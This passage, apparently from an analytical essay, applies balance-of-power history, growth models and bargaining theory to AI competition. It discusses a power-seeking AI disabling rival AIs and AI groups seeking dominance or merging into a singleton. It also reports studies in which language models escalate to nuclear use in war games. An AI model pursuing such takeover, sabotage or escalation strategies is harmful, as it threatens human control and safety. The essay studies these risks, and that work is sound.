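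*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), the companion book, counts an alliance as balancing only if its members aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. It also counts arming at home and copying the leader's methods as balancing. A state that sided with the strongest power against a local enemy was bandwagoning. The book looks at what states tried as well as who won, because states might have balanced and still failed.

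In many regions, one power came to dominate. Assyria dominated the Middle East, the Mauryas most of India and Rome the Mediterranean. Qin had conquered all its Chinese rivals by 221 BCE. The Aztecs and Incas built empires in the Americas, and China led a fairly stable order in East Asia for centuries. Persia failed to conquer Greece, but many Greek cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia, and the sea was an important barrier.

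These cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because there are few of them and two of the eight studies concern the rise of Rome. But they are enough to refute the claim that coalitions nearly always form in time. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 Duck of Minerva post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, after reviewing four books on the subject. He thought a weaker theory might survive, in which states try to balance but don't necessarily succeed.

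An expansionist can exploit a coalition's weaknesses, as Qin did. Its rivals allied against it several times, but Qin made friends with distant states while it attacked nearby ones, and it bribed its enemies' ministers. Napoleon likewise tried to divide his opponents when he offered Hanover to Prussia.

If coalitions so often failed, something else must have limited the size of empires. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the best explanations lay outside balance-of-power theory. Kaufman and colleagues suggest several explanations that their case studies could examine. An empire might lack the administrators to turn conquered land into more power, or conquered people might be so attached to their own identity that they kept rebelling. A growing empire also met new opponents at its edges, who learned to copy its institutions. Russia entered European politics from the edge, as the United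 States did later.

AI could considerably weaken the first two of these checks. It could make administration cheaper, and a captured data centre has no identity of its own to defend. New opponents may still appear, since developers with open models are only months behind the leaders. But if AI removes the checks that limited most empires, containing a dominant power will depend more on coalitions, which have a poor record.

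### How long a coalition has

Suppose an attacker's strength relative to its rivals doubles every D years, and a coalition needs L years to form. By the time the coalition is ready, the attacker's relative strength has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D).

| Time to form a coalition (L) | D = 20 years | D = 1 year | D = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.07 | 4 | 256 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.4 | 4 |
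| 1 month | 1.003 | 1.06 | 1.3 |

A two-year delay in forming a coalition hardly matters against a kingdom that needs 20 years to double its relative strength, but an AI group that doubles its relative strength every year would quadruple it in that time.

Whether the coalition can still win depends on how strong it was at first. If its members together have C times the attacker's strength, they will still be stronger when they are ready only if

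L < D × log₂C.

Three allies that each have 60% of an attacker's strength together have 1.8 times its strength. If the attacker's strength relative to theirs doubles every 20 years, they have about 17 years to form a coalition before it is as strong as all three combined. If it doubles every year, they have about ten months.

D measures growth relative to rivals, so fast growth alone doesn't create this problem. If everyone's computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the world's rate in 2026, their relative strength would stay the same. If an attacker's capacity grew 4.5-fold a year while its rivals' grew 3.4-fold, its relative strength would double in about two and a half years. It could do this by investing more, without attacking anyone.

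### Would AI make defenders faster too?

Defenders could use AI to detect threats, negotiate and mobilise sooner. The formula depends only on the ratio of L to D, so if AI cut both to a tenth, a coalition would have the same chance as before. But L includes several delays, and AI may not shorten them all.

Suppose D is one year and the three allies above would normally need two years to respond: six months to notice the threat, a year to agree on a response and six months to mobilise. If AI makes noticing and agreeing ten times faster, the total falls to about eight months. The attacker grows by a factor of 1.6 in that time, and the allies can still stop it. If AI speeds up only the noticing and governments still take a year to agree, the total is nearly 19 months. The attacker then grows by a factor of 2.9, which is too much for the allies to stop.

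Noticing an expansionist AI may be the easiest part of balancing to speed up, but it isn't automatic. OpenAI was slow to understand even what its own agents were doing, and an expansionist AI that tried to hide would be harder to notice. Defenders would also need to agree that what they had noticed was a threat, and a false alarm could start an unnecessary war.

AI negotiators could work through thousands of possible agreements in a day, and alliances that members could enforce would reduce the risk of separate peaces. But elected governments may want weeks of debate before going to war. An attacker could also use AI to negotiate, making each potential coalition member a private offer, as Napoleon did with Prussia, and revising it every hour.

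How fast a coalition can mobilise depends on what it needs. Software defences can spread to every member in minutes, whereas new chips and power stations take months or years. The best preparation may be to do the slow parts in advance, as the allies of 1815 did. States could agree on what would count as an attack, who would contribute what, and who could order a response without another vote.

### Stronger than anyone or stronger than everyone

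Duck of Minerva's *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* quotes the Renaissance historian Francesco Guicciardini on why Naples, Milan and Florence allied against Venice. The Venetians were stronger than any one of the three but much weaker than all of them together. Millidge makes the same distinction about AI, noting a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". If one AI group has 40% of the world's computing power and three others have 20% each, the leader has twice as much as any rival, but the rivals together have 50% more than the leader.

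Millidge compares coalitions to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. For example, a new strain of influenza spreads easily while few people are immune to it. As it becomes common, more people acquire immunity, and its advantage over rarer strains shrinks. He calls this the "continuum limit" of coalition politics, meaning that many small adjustments by many rivals have the same effect as one alliance.

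Balancing changes the earlier example, in which an expansionist type grew 10% faster than its rivals in every generation. Suppose the advantage is 10% when the type is rare and falls by two percentage points for every tenth of the population the type makes up. The advantage disappears when the type reaches half the population, so it stops spreading there instead of taking over. If rivals resisted more strongly, it would stop at a smaller share.

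However, delay is harder to recover from in politics than in biology. A strain of influenza that spreads too far before people become immune can still decline later, because other strains usually survive somewhere. A conqueror that gains more than half of all military power before its rivals react may destroy them, leaving nobody to reverse its gains.

Weaker powers may also prefer to join the leader. Bavaria fought beside Napoleon in 1805 and gained territory, but changed sides days before the Battle of Leipzig. Millidge similarly suggests that AI minds able to merge might find it better to join a growing "super-mind" than to stay independent, which could eventually produce a singleton. He expects such a mind to need values that its members could accept, which might restrain it. But members that joined mainly out of fear would have little power to bargain over its values.

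### When attack is easier than defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Where attack is easy, a coalition may have no time to form, and each state has reason to strike first. The evidence for this from past wars is thin. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the First World War has been both the main source of hypotheses on the subject and the main test of them. Ted Hopf made one of the few wider comparisons, between Europe in 1495–1521 and in 1521–59. War was about equally frequent in the two periods although the number of leading powers had changed, which Hopf attributed to an unchanged offence-defence balance.

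Computer security shows more clearly how AI might alter the balance. Imagine a system with 100 flaws, any of which lets an attacker in. If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found, so the attack has a 99% chance of success. Even if each side finds 99 flaws, the chance is still 99%, because the attacker has probably found the one the defender missed. The attack fails once the defender has found all 100.

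This example exaggerates the contrast, because real systems have several layers of protection and some flaws matter more than others. Still, it shows why better AI could favour attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders can also look for flaws before they release their software, provided their models are as good as the attackers'.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a model of this problem in *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether the first highly capable, power-seeking AI could permanently disable a second one before it was ready to defend itself. Both AIs need the same "takeoff" time, TT, to become able to act. The first then needs an attack time, AT. The second starts later by a lag, LT, and needs a defence time, DT. The attack is ready at TT + AT and the defence at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the attack succeeds if

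AT < LT + DT.

The head start therefore favours the attacker. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, the first AI wins easily. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the second AI has its defence ready 12 days before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow for uncertainty. If the standard deviation in this second case is 3 days for both the lag and the attack time, and 1 day for the defence time, the 12-day gap has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days. The attack then has only a 0.3% chance of success.

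An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In an extended version of the model, it compares the value of attacking, given its chance p of winning, with the value of leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 1 to it, a failed attack 0 and peaceful coexistence v. It attacks only if p is greater than v. With a 60% chance of winning, an expansionist AI that values coexistence at 0.5 will attack, while an AI with modest aims that values coexistence at 0.9 will not. If a failed attack left the AI no worse off than coexistence, any chance of winning would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure worse for the attacker, and building AIs whose goals give them little to gain from having everything.

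More rivals also make attack less attractive. If an AI has a 90% chance of disabling any one rival, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, it has only a 59% chance of disabling all five of five rivals. It must also divide its resources among them, and it may not know whether it is in the lead. But five rivals that run the same model and software might all have the same flaw, and the chance of disabling all of them could then stay close to 90%. A coalition is therefore safer if its members use different systems.

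The model leaves out much of what made balancing work against Napoleon. Its AIs fight once, don't bargain and don't defend each other. A finished defence stops every later attack, and a successful attack disables the rival for good. Austria lost to Napoleon four times between 1797 and 1809, but recovered each time and fought him again in 1813. An AI group with hidden backups might recover too, if its allies gave it somewhere to run them. The model is therefore most useful for judging a sudden attack on a rival that has no allies and can't recover.

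### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to stop a leader without assembling a coalition. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, a rival could sabotage its project, first by interfering with its software and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. The paper called the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

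Unlike the coalitions of 1805, the proposal needs only one determined state to carry out the sabotage, so free-riding by other states matters less. That state can also act without waiting for allies, so L could be quite short.

But the time that sabotage gains depends on how fast the leader recovers. Destroying half of the leader's relative strength sets it back a year if that strength doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every three months. Repeated attacks could gain more time, but each would increase the risk of war. The saboteur would also have to hit chips or power supplies, since the leader could restore erased models from copies.

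A rival also has to know when to act. Satellites can show it a large data centre but not a better training method, which might matter more. If it waits for clear proof, the leader may already have defences that can stop its sabotage, but acting on weak evidence could mean attacking an ordinary commercial project and starting the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

The threat of sabotage could also encourage what it is meant to deter, because a leader that expects it has a reason to work in secret, hurry or disable the potential saboteurs first. Its response depends partly on its values. A government that wants security might accept inspections in return for a promise that nobody will attack its data centres. A government or AI group that values dominance for its own sake would give up more by agreeing, and might risk sabotage instead.

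### Language models in crisis games

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models would behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began without a crisis.

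All five models the researchers tested escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arsenals and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was especially violent. These models are now mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games between two nuclear powers. Each side announced its intentions before choosing its action, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing badly. Threats provoked further escalation more often than compliance, which suggests that deterrence by sabotage might work poorly if models like these were making the decisions.

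GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end and lost them, but it became far more aggressive when it knew a deadline was coming. A government that feared its rival would soon be too strong to stop would face a similar deadline.

These results don't show that the same models would launch real weapons. A model may recognise that it is in a game and play to win, and much of its training text about nuclear crises is fiction or strategic theory. The designer also chooses which actions are possible and how the game rewards them. Human players take risks in war games that they would not take in office, so a fair test compares models with people in the same game.

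In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed on many particular actions. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described the imaginary players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict a rival's reaction could therefore misjudge a rival whose leaders had unusual values.

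Payne's games are more useful as a warning about how models may reason under pressure than as an estimate of how often they would start a war. We can learn even less from them about balancing, because each game had only two sides, so no model had to decide whether to help a threatened neighbour or to accept territory, like Hanover, in return for staying out.

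## Davidson's growth model: outgrowing rivals without war

Coalitions formed against Napoleon because he kept invading his neighbours. A country that grew faster than its rivals might come to dominate them without giving them such an obvious reason to unite. Industrial Britain pulled ahead partly this way, though it also fought many wars, and its lead didn't last.

### Britain's temporary lead

Britain's share of world industrial production rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, according to Crafts's *Industrialization* (2014), while China's fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. By 1913, Britain's share had fallen to 13.6% and the United States' had reached 32%. A League of Nations series in *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* (Fordham's Modern History Sourcebook) puts Britain's share higher, at 31.8% in 1870, but also shows it falling to 14% by 1913.

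British industry kept growing, but its rivals grew faster. Between the late 1850s and the early twentieth century, Britain's yearly output of pig iron rose from 3.6 to 8.8 million tons, while Germany's rose from 0.4 to 7.9 million.

Parliament had tried to keep the new technology at home. Until 1825 skilled mechanics could not legally leave Britain, and until 1843 nobody could legally export textile machinery, according to *A History of Western Society*. Many workers left anyway, including William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who introduced British methods abroad. Another emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked how he got out of England with his cutlery tools. Jeremy, who quotes the letter in *Damming the Flood* (1977), concludes that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

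Losing trade with the leader could even help followers. The Napoleonic Wars cut some parts of the French Empire off from British goods more than others. Juhász (2014), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that mechanised cotton spinning expanded more in the regions better protected from British competition.

Britain's rivals also had strengths. Germany's output per person rose from 56% of the British level in 1871 to 74% in 1913, partly because workers moved from farms to more productive jobs, as Crafts explains in *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (2020). In 1910 Germany had 25,000 university students of science and technology, while Britain had 3,000. The United States had a much larger home market and cheaper energy than Britain.

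Britain's cotton industry held its lead for much longer. Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903, though the technology was no longer secret and Lancashire's wages were about six times Japan's. Crafts attributes this to the region's concentration of suppliers, skilled workers and marketing expertise, which was hard to reproduce elsewhere. An AI leader could have similar advantages that rivals can't reproduce just by copying its technology.

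### When bigger economies grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could turn a temporary lead like Britain's into lasting dominance. He considers only the economics and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

If two economies both grow at 3% a year, one that starts 50% larger will still be 50% larger a century later. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. An economy could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend, and each round of growth could be faster than the last. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

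The simplest version of his model makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If Y is output and k is a constant, the growth rate is kY, and output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

If the leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40, and k is 0.0005, the leader initially grows at 3% a year and the follower at 2%.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
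|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. After 20 years the leader has gained only nine percentage points, and rivals might not be alarmed. By year 30 the leader's economy is growing at 30% a year and the follower's at 5%.

The follower is on the same path as the leader, but about 17 years behind. A fixed delay matters more as growth speeds up, because the leader's output doubles more times during it. In Davidson's own example, a leader that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the follower.

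The formula can't hold forever, since it gives the leader infinite output after 33 years and four months. Real growth would slow as land, energy or useful discoveries ran out. The follower could then start to catch up, so the leader's final share would depend partly on what it did with its lead before growth slowed.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade share the benefits of one another's growth, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. The other countries produce the remaining 75%, and they would outgrow the United States if they traded among themselves. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of the world's output.

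Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of the world economy rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would increase the American share from 25% to about 72%. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very small share. A bloc would need a smaller increase, since on Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of the world's output.

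A trading bloc is a kind of coalition, but it may be easier to hold together than the alliances against Napoleon. Its members usually profit from each exchange, whereas Austria lost soldiers and money each time it fought.

But no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover much of what is known at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would soon recover if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate better terms.

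This example assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only one-third of theirs, its share would drop to 43%, and the others would then outgrow it. A leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers would be in a weak position to make such threats.

### Keeping technology from rivals

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build by showing that performance improved when a model did more computing before answering. Anyone who buys access to a model can also train another on its outputs, and a rival that gets hold of a chip or robot can take it apart.

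Trade would spread technology even if nobody stole it. Suppose American companies had the best AI. It would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American AI might therefore tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

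A government could ban such sales, but every company would lose money by obeying. Davidson thinks that only a large, coordinated effort would work, and that Americans would have to accept being poorer and shutting out friendly democracies. He suggests two ways it might happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and block trade. Or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

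Members of such a bloc might worry about being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make binding promises not to split. Within a single country, the government could prevent a split.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would.

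### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could claim much of the rest. If every country took space resources in proportion to its economy, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards. Its share would rise only if moving first gave it a disproportionate advantage, and he leaves open whether it would.

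Even dividing the solar system's energy in proportion to economic output could make a lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once discoveries run out, others will copy its methods and catch up. But if the country takes 90% of the solar system's energy before then, the others will still have only a tenth of it, even after learning everything the leader knows.

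Britain's lead in steam engines gave it no such control over other countries' coal. Once Germany and the United States had the technology, they had plenty of their own coal to fuel it.

### Could a small lead be enough?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how fast technology would spread. If AI made research in the leading country 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because fewer people would know the secrets and it would be easier to prevent AI systems from revealing them.

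Davidson replied that the followers would have capable AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as invention because copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that six months could be a very long time, since at 100 times the normal speed it would equal 50 years of progress, and that AI from six months earlier might be of little help in copying the leader's products. He argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead during the fastest period of AI progress and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

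Davidson accepts that copying might be too slow during that period, but he expects the period to end when AI can no longer improve its own software quickly. Followers would then get equally good AI, and they could catch up if building the robot economy still took many years. The main disagreement is therefore about how much physical growth the leader could achieve before losing its software lead.

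Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world's factories, machines and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would need almost nine doublings to match that, so if its lead lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson initially estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years, even if everyone else's capital didn't grow. He later concluded that the company would have better AI by the time the race began, which made success more plausible, though he still thought it unlikely.

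Existing firms could also delay the leader. For example, ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI would find ways around this, such as buying ASML, bribing its employees or hiring its suppliers. Davidson thinks copying ASML's factories would still take months, because they contain years of its suppliers' output and much of the company's knowledge is on offline computers or in people's heads. Davidson's point seems stronger if several companies are close behind the leader, since ASML could then sell to one of them.

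Some of Kokotajlo's suggestions go beyond peaceful growth. He says his small country would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space, or the rest of the world would catch up. He also expects a leader to sabotage its rivals if they are about to develop similar AI. He compares robots on German soil to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies, but Europeans had often taken those colonies by force.

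Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questions whether outgrowing the world would bring dominance. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. A country with a large enough technological lead might eventually be able to disable those weapons, but until then a much smaller nuclear-armed country could still refuse its demands.

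### How far behind are followers?

Measurements from 2026 put followers in AI between about three and eight months behind:

- The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported for open models in May was an average since January, on an index that combines many tests.
- CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.
- DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.
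- More recent results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind in hacking skills, and about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The shorter estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though it warns that the private tests may exaggerate the gap if outside companies run the open models badly. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months would give the same lag that CAISI found. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies haven't released.

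If followers stay a fixed time behind the leader, the leader's advantage in output depends on how fast output doubles. The table shows the ratio of the leader's output to a follower's, assuming that a lag in AI leads to an equal lag in output.

| Lag | Output doubles every 30 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.01 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.02 | 1.6 | 256 |

These lags would hardly matter at anything like today's growth rates, and would give one country overwhelming dominance only if whole economies doubled in a few weeks or months. The lag in output might also be shorter or longer than the lag in AI, because factories and power stations take time to build.

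The 2026 figures favour Davidson over Kokotajlo for now, since followers are close behind. But most of those figures come from a period when people did much of the work of AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If followers start falling further behind each year, that would be evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

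### Which traits would win?

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would not invade anyone, and most of its customers would gain from trading with it, so other states would lack their usual reason to unite against it. Most of its gain in share of world output would come near the end, so states that waited for a clear threat might act too late. They would also find it hard to justify attacking a country that had attacked nobody. They could still refuse to trade with it or sabotage its data centres, so it would have to grow without frightening them.

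Competition of this kind would favour groups that reinvest more of their income, even if their rivals spend the difference on helping people. Suppose two AI groups of equal size earn 50% a year on what they reinvest. If one reinvests 80% of its income and the other 40%, they grow by 40% and 20% a year, and after ten years the first has 82% of their combined resources.

Accelerating growth can weaken this effect, because an early lead may matter more than a higher rate of reinvestment. If a group's growth rate is proportional to its size times the share of income it reinvests, a group of size 60 that reinvests 50% still outgrows one of size 40 that reinvests 70% (60 × 0.5 = 30, and 40 × 0.7 = 28). The winner's values would then depend largely on which group happened to be ahead when growth took off. There might be only one such race, with no later rounds of selection to correct the result.

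The other favoured trait is a willingness to withhold technology even when selling it would be profitable. Suppose a sale would raise the leader's output from 60 to 66 and everyone else's from 40 to 54. The leader would be richer, but its share would fall from 60% to 55%. A leader that wanted dominance more than prosperity would refuse the sale. If Davidson is right that only a determined effort can stop technology from spreading, dominance would tend to go to leaders willing to refuse such sales.

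AI would make it easier to avoid helping rivals. Britain's bans failed partly because individual mechanics could earn more abroad, and American companies would have similar reasons to sell. Copies of one model working for the same group would not profit personally from helping a rival. Davidson also expects a single company to be better than a country at refusing trades that would help its rivals.

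Neither trait necessarily indicates expansionist values. A group might reinvest for decades because it wants to cure diseases later, and a government might restrict chip exports because it fears an attack. Both would be expanding their share of the world's resources as a means to something else. A group that wanted resources for their own sake might even make the sale above, because it would immediately gain six units of output. It would refuse only if it was patient and expected its share to matter more later, for example when countries divided up the energy of the solar system.

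## Germany and Russia in 1914: verifiable commitments

A country that is outgrowing its rivals has to hope they won't attack while they can still win. Russia was in this position in 1914, with a growing economy and a four-year rearmament plan. In May, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the head of the foreign office, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. Moltke wanted a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (Roads to the Great War, 2021) quotes Jagow's record of the conversation, according to which Moltke thought Germany was "still more or less a match" for its enemies.

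German generals had asked for preventive wars before 1914. Moltke's uncle, who once held the same post, did so in 1875 and 1887, and Alfred von Schlieffen did so in 1905, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. Germany stayed at peace each time, so the generals' wishes alone can't explain 1914. On 29 July 1914, Moltke pressed the chancellor to mobilise against Russia, though he expected France to join the war (Moltke 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

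Historians disagree about how much this fear of decline mattered and whether only Germany felt it. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's war was preventive but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders, so he doesn't think this motive makes Germany the main culprit.

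### The promise Russia could not make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all, since war destroys things they could have shared. If both sides know their chances of winning, some division of what they are disputing will always leave each better off than fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on such a division.

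One problem is that leaders have reason to misstate what they know about their own strength and resolve. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Jagow, Germany's foreign secretary, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect.

The other reason is a commitment problem. Fearon suggests that Russia's leaders might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, by pushing too hard in the Balkans. But nobody could have held them to this promise once Russia was stronger. Fear of decline did make German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

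Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The declining side has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now but only 0.4 later, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

| | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Bargain later, with no binding promise | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Binding promise of 0.6 to the declining side | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rising side could later get 0.55 by fighting, so it would never leave its rival more than 0.45. The declining side can get 0.55 by fighting now, so it attacks. A binding promise to leave the declining side between 0.55 and 0.65 would make both sides better off than war.

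Neither side in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, though it doesn't expect to be attacked. A state without expansionist values can therefore gain territory through a preventive war.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

The rising side could also try to buy peace by giving up more today. Fearon allows for this in a model with many periods. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance in the next period. Let c be the declining side's cost of war, and δ the value it puts on next period's share compared with this period's. Even if the rising side gives up everything today, its rival will attack if

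δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose each period is a year and δ is 0.95. If the rising side's chance jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 in one year, the left side of the inequality is 0.17, the right side is close to zero, and war follows. If its chance rises by the same total over ten years, at 0.02 a year, the left side is negative every year, and the rising side can always offer enough to keep the peace. AI progress would be more dangerous if it came in jumps, or if it moved power between rivals faster than they could compensate each other.

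Fearon describes two other commitment problems. The first arises when striking first gives a large advantage, because neither side can trust the other not to do it. If war costs each side 0.05, no peaceful division is safe when a side's chance of winning is more than ten percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second. The second arises when a concession would change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it thought he would use them to demand more. Powell (2006) argues that all three problems share the same basic mechanism.

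Seeing what a rival is building might prevent some of these wars even without a promise. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises a model he developed with Alexandre Debs. Most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see that choice perfectly, the state would know that investing meant war and wouldn't do it. Russia doesn't fit this model well, since Moltke knew about its rearmament and Russia kept rearming anyway.

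*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one of them builds it. This risk might fall if the states' AI systems could make promises that a rival could check.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied such promises using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, both have reason to defect, so both get 1.

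In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered what would happen if each player submitted a program that could read the other's code before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switched to a different program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair is called a program equilibrium.

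CliqueBot is fragile, because it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra blank line. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out an earlier result by Andrew Critch and colleagues that two DupocBots will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other.

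The argument is roughly this. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. Their code shows that if a short enough proof of X exists, both will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

In the 1914 example, the rising side would submit a program that gives its rival 0.6 of the prize every year, as long as the rival doesn't attack. The program would also need control of the prize. A program that only announced the transfers would be no better than a treaty, because its owner could ignore it.

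### Language models as players

Proofs of this kind work for short programs that people wrote for the purpose. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict what a program would do just by reading it. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

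The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random text. Mistral Small, a small open model, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code when it reasoned step by step. Strategies that involved chance were harder to judge.

Current models would probably do better. But even o4-mini misjudged about one strategy in eight, though none had been written to fool it, and a rival with a prize at stake would try to.

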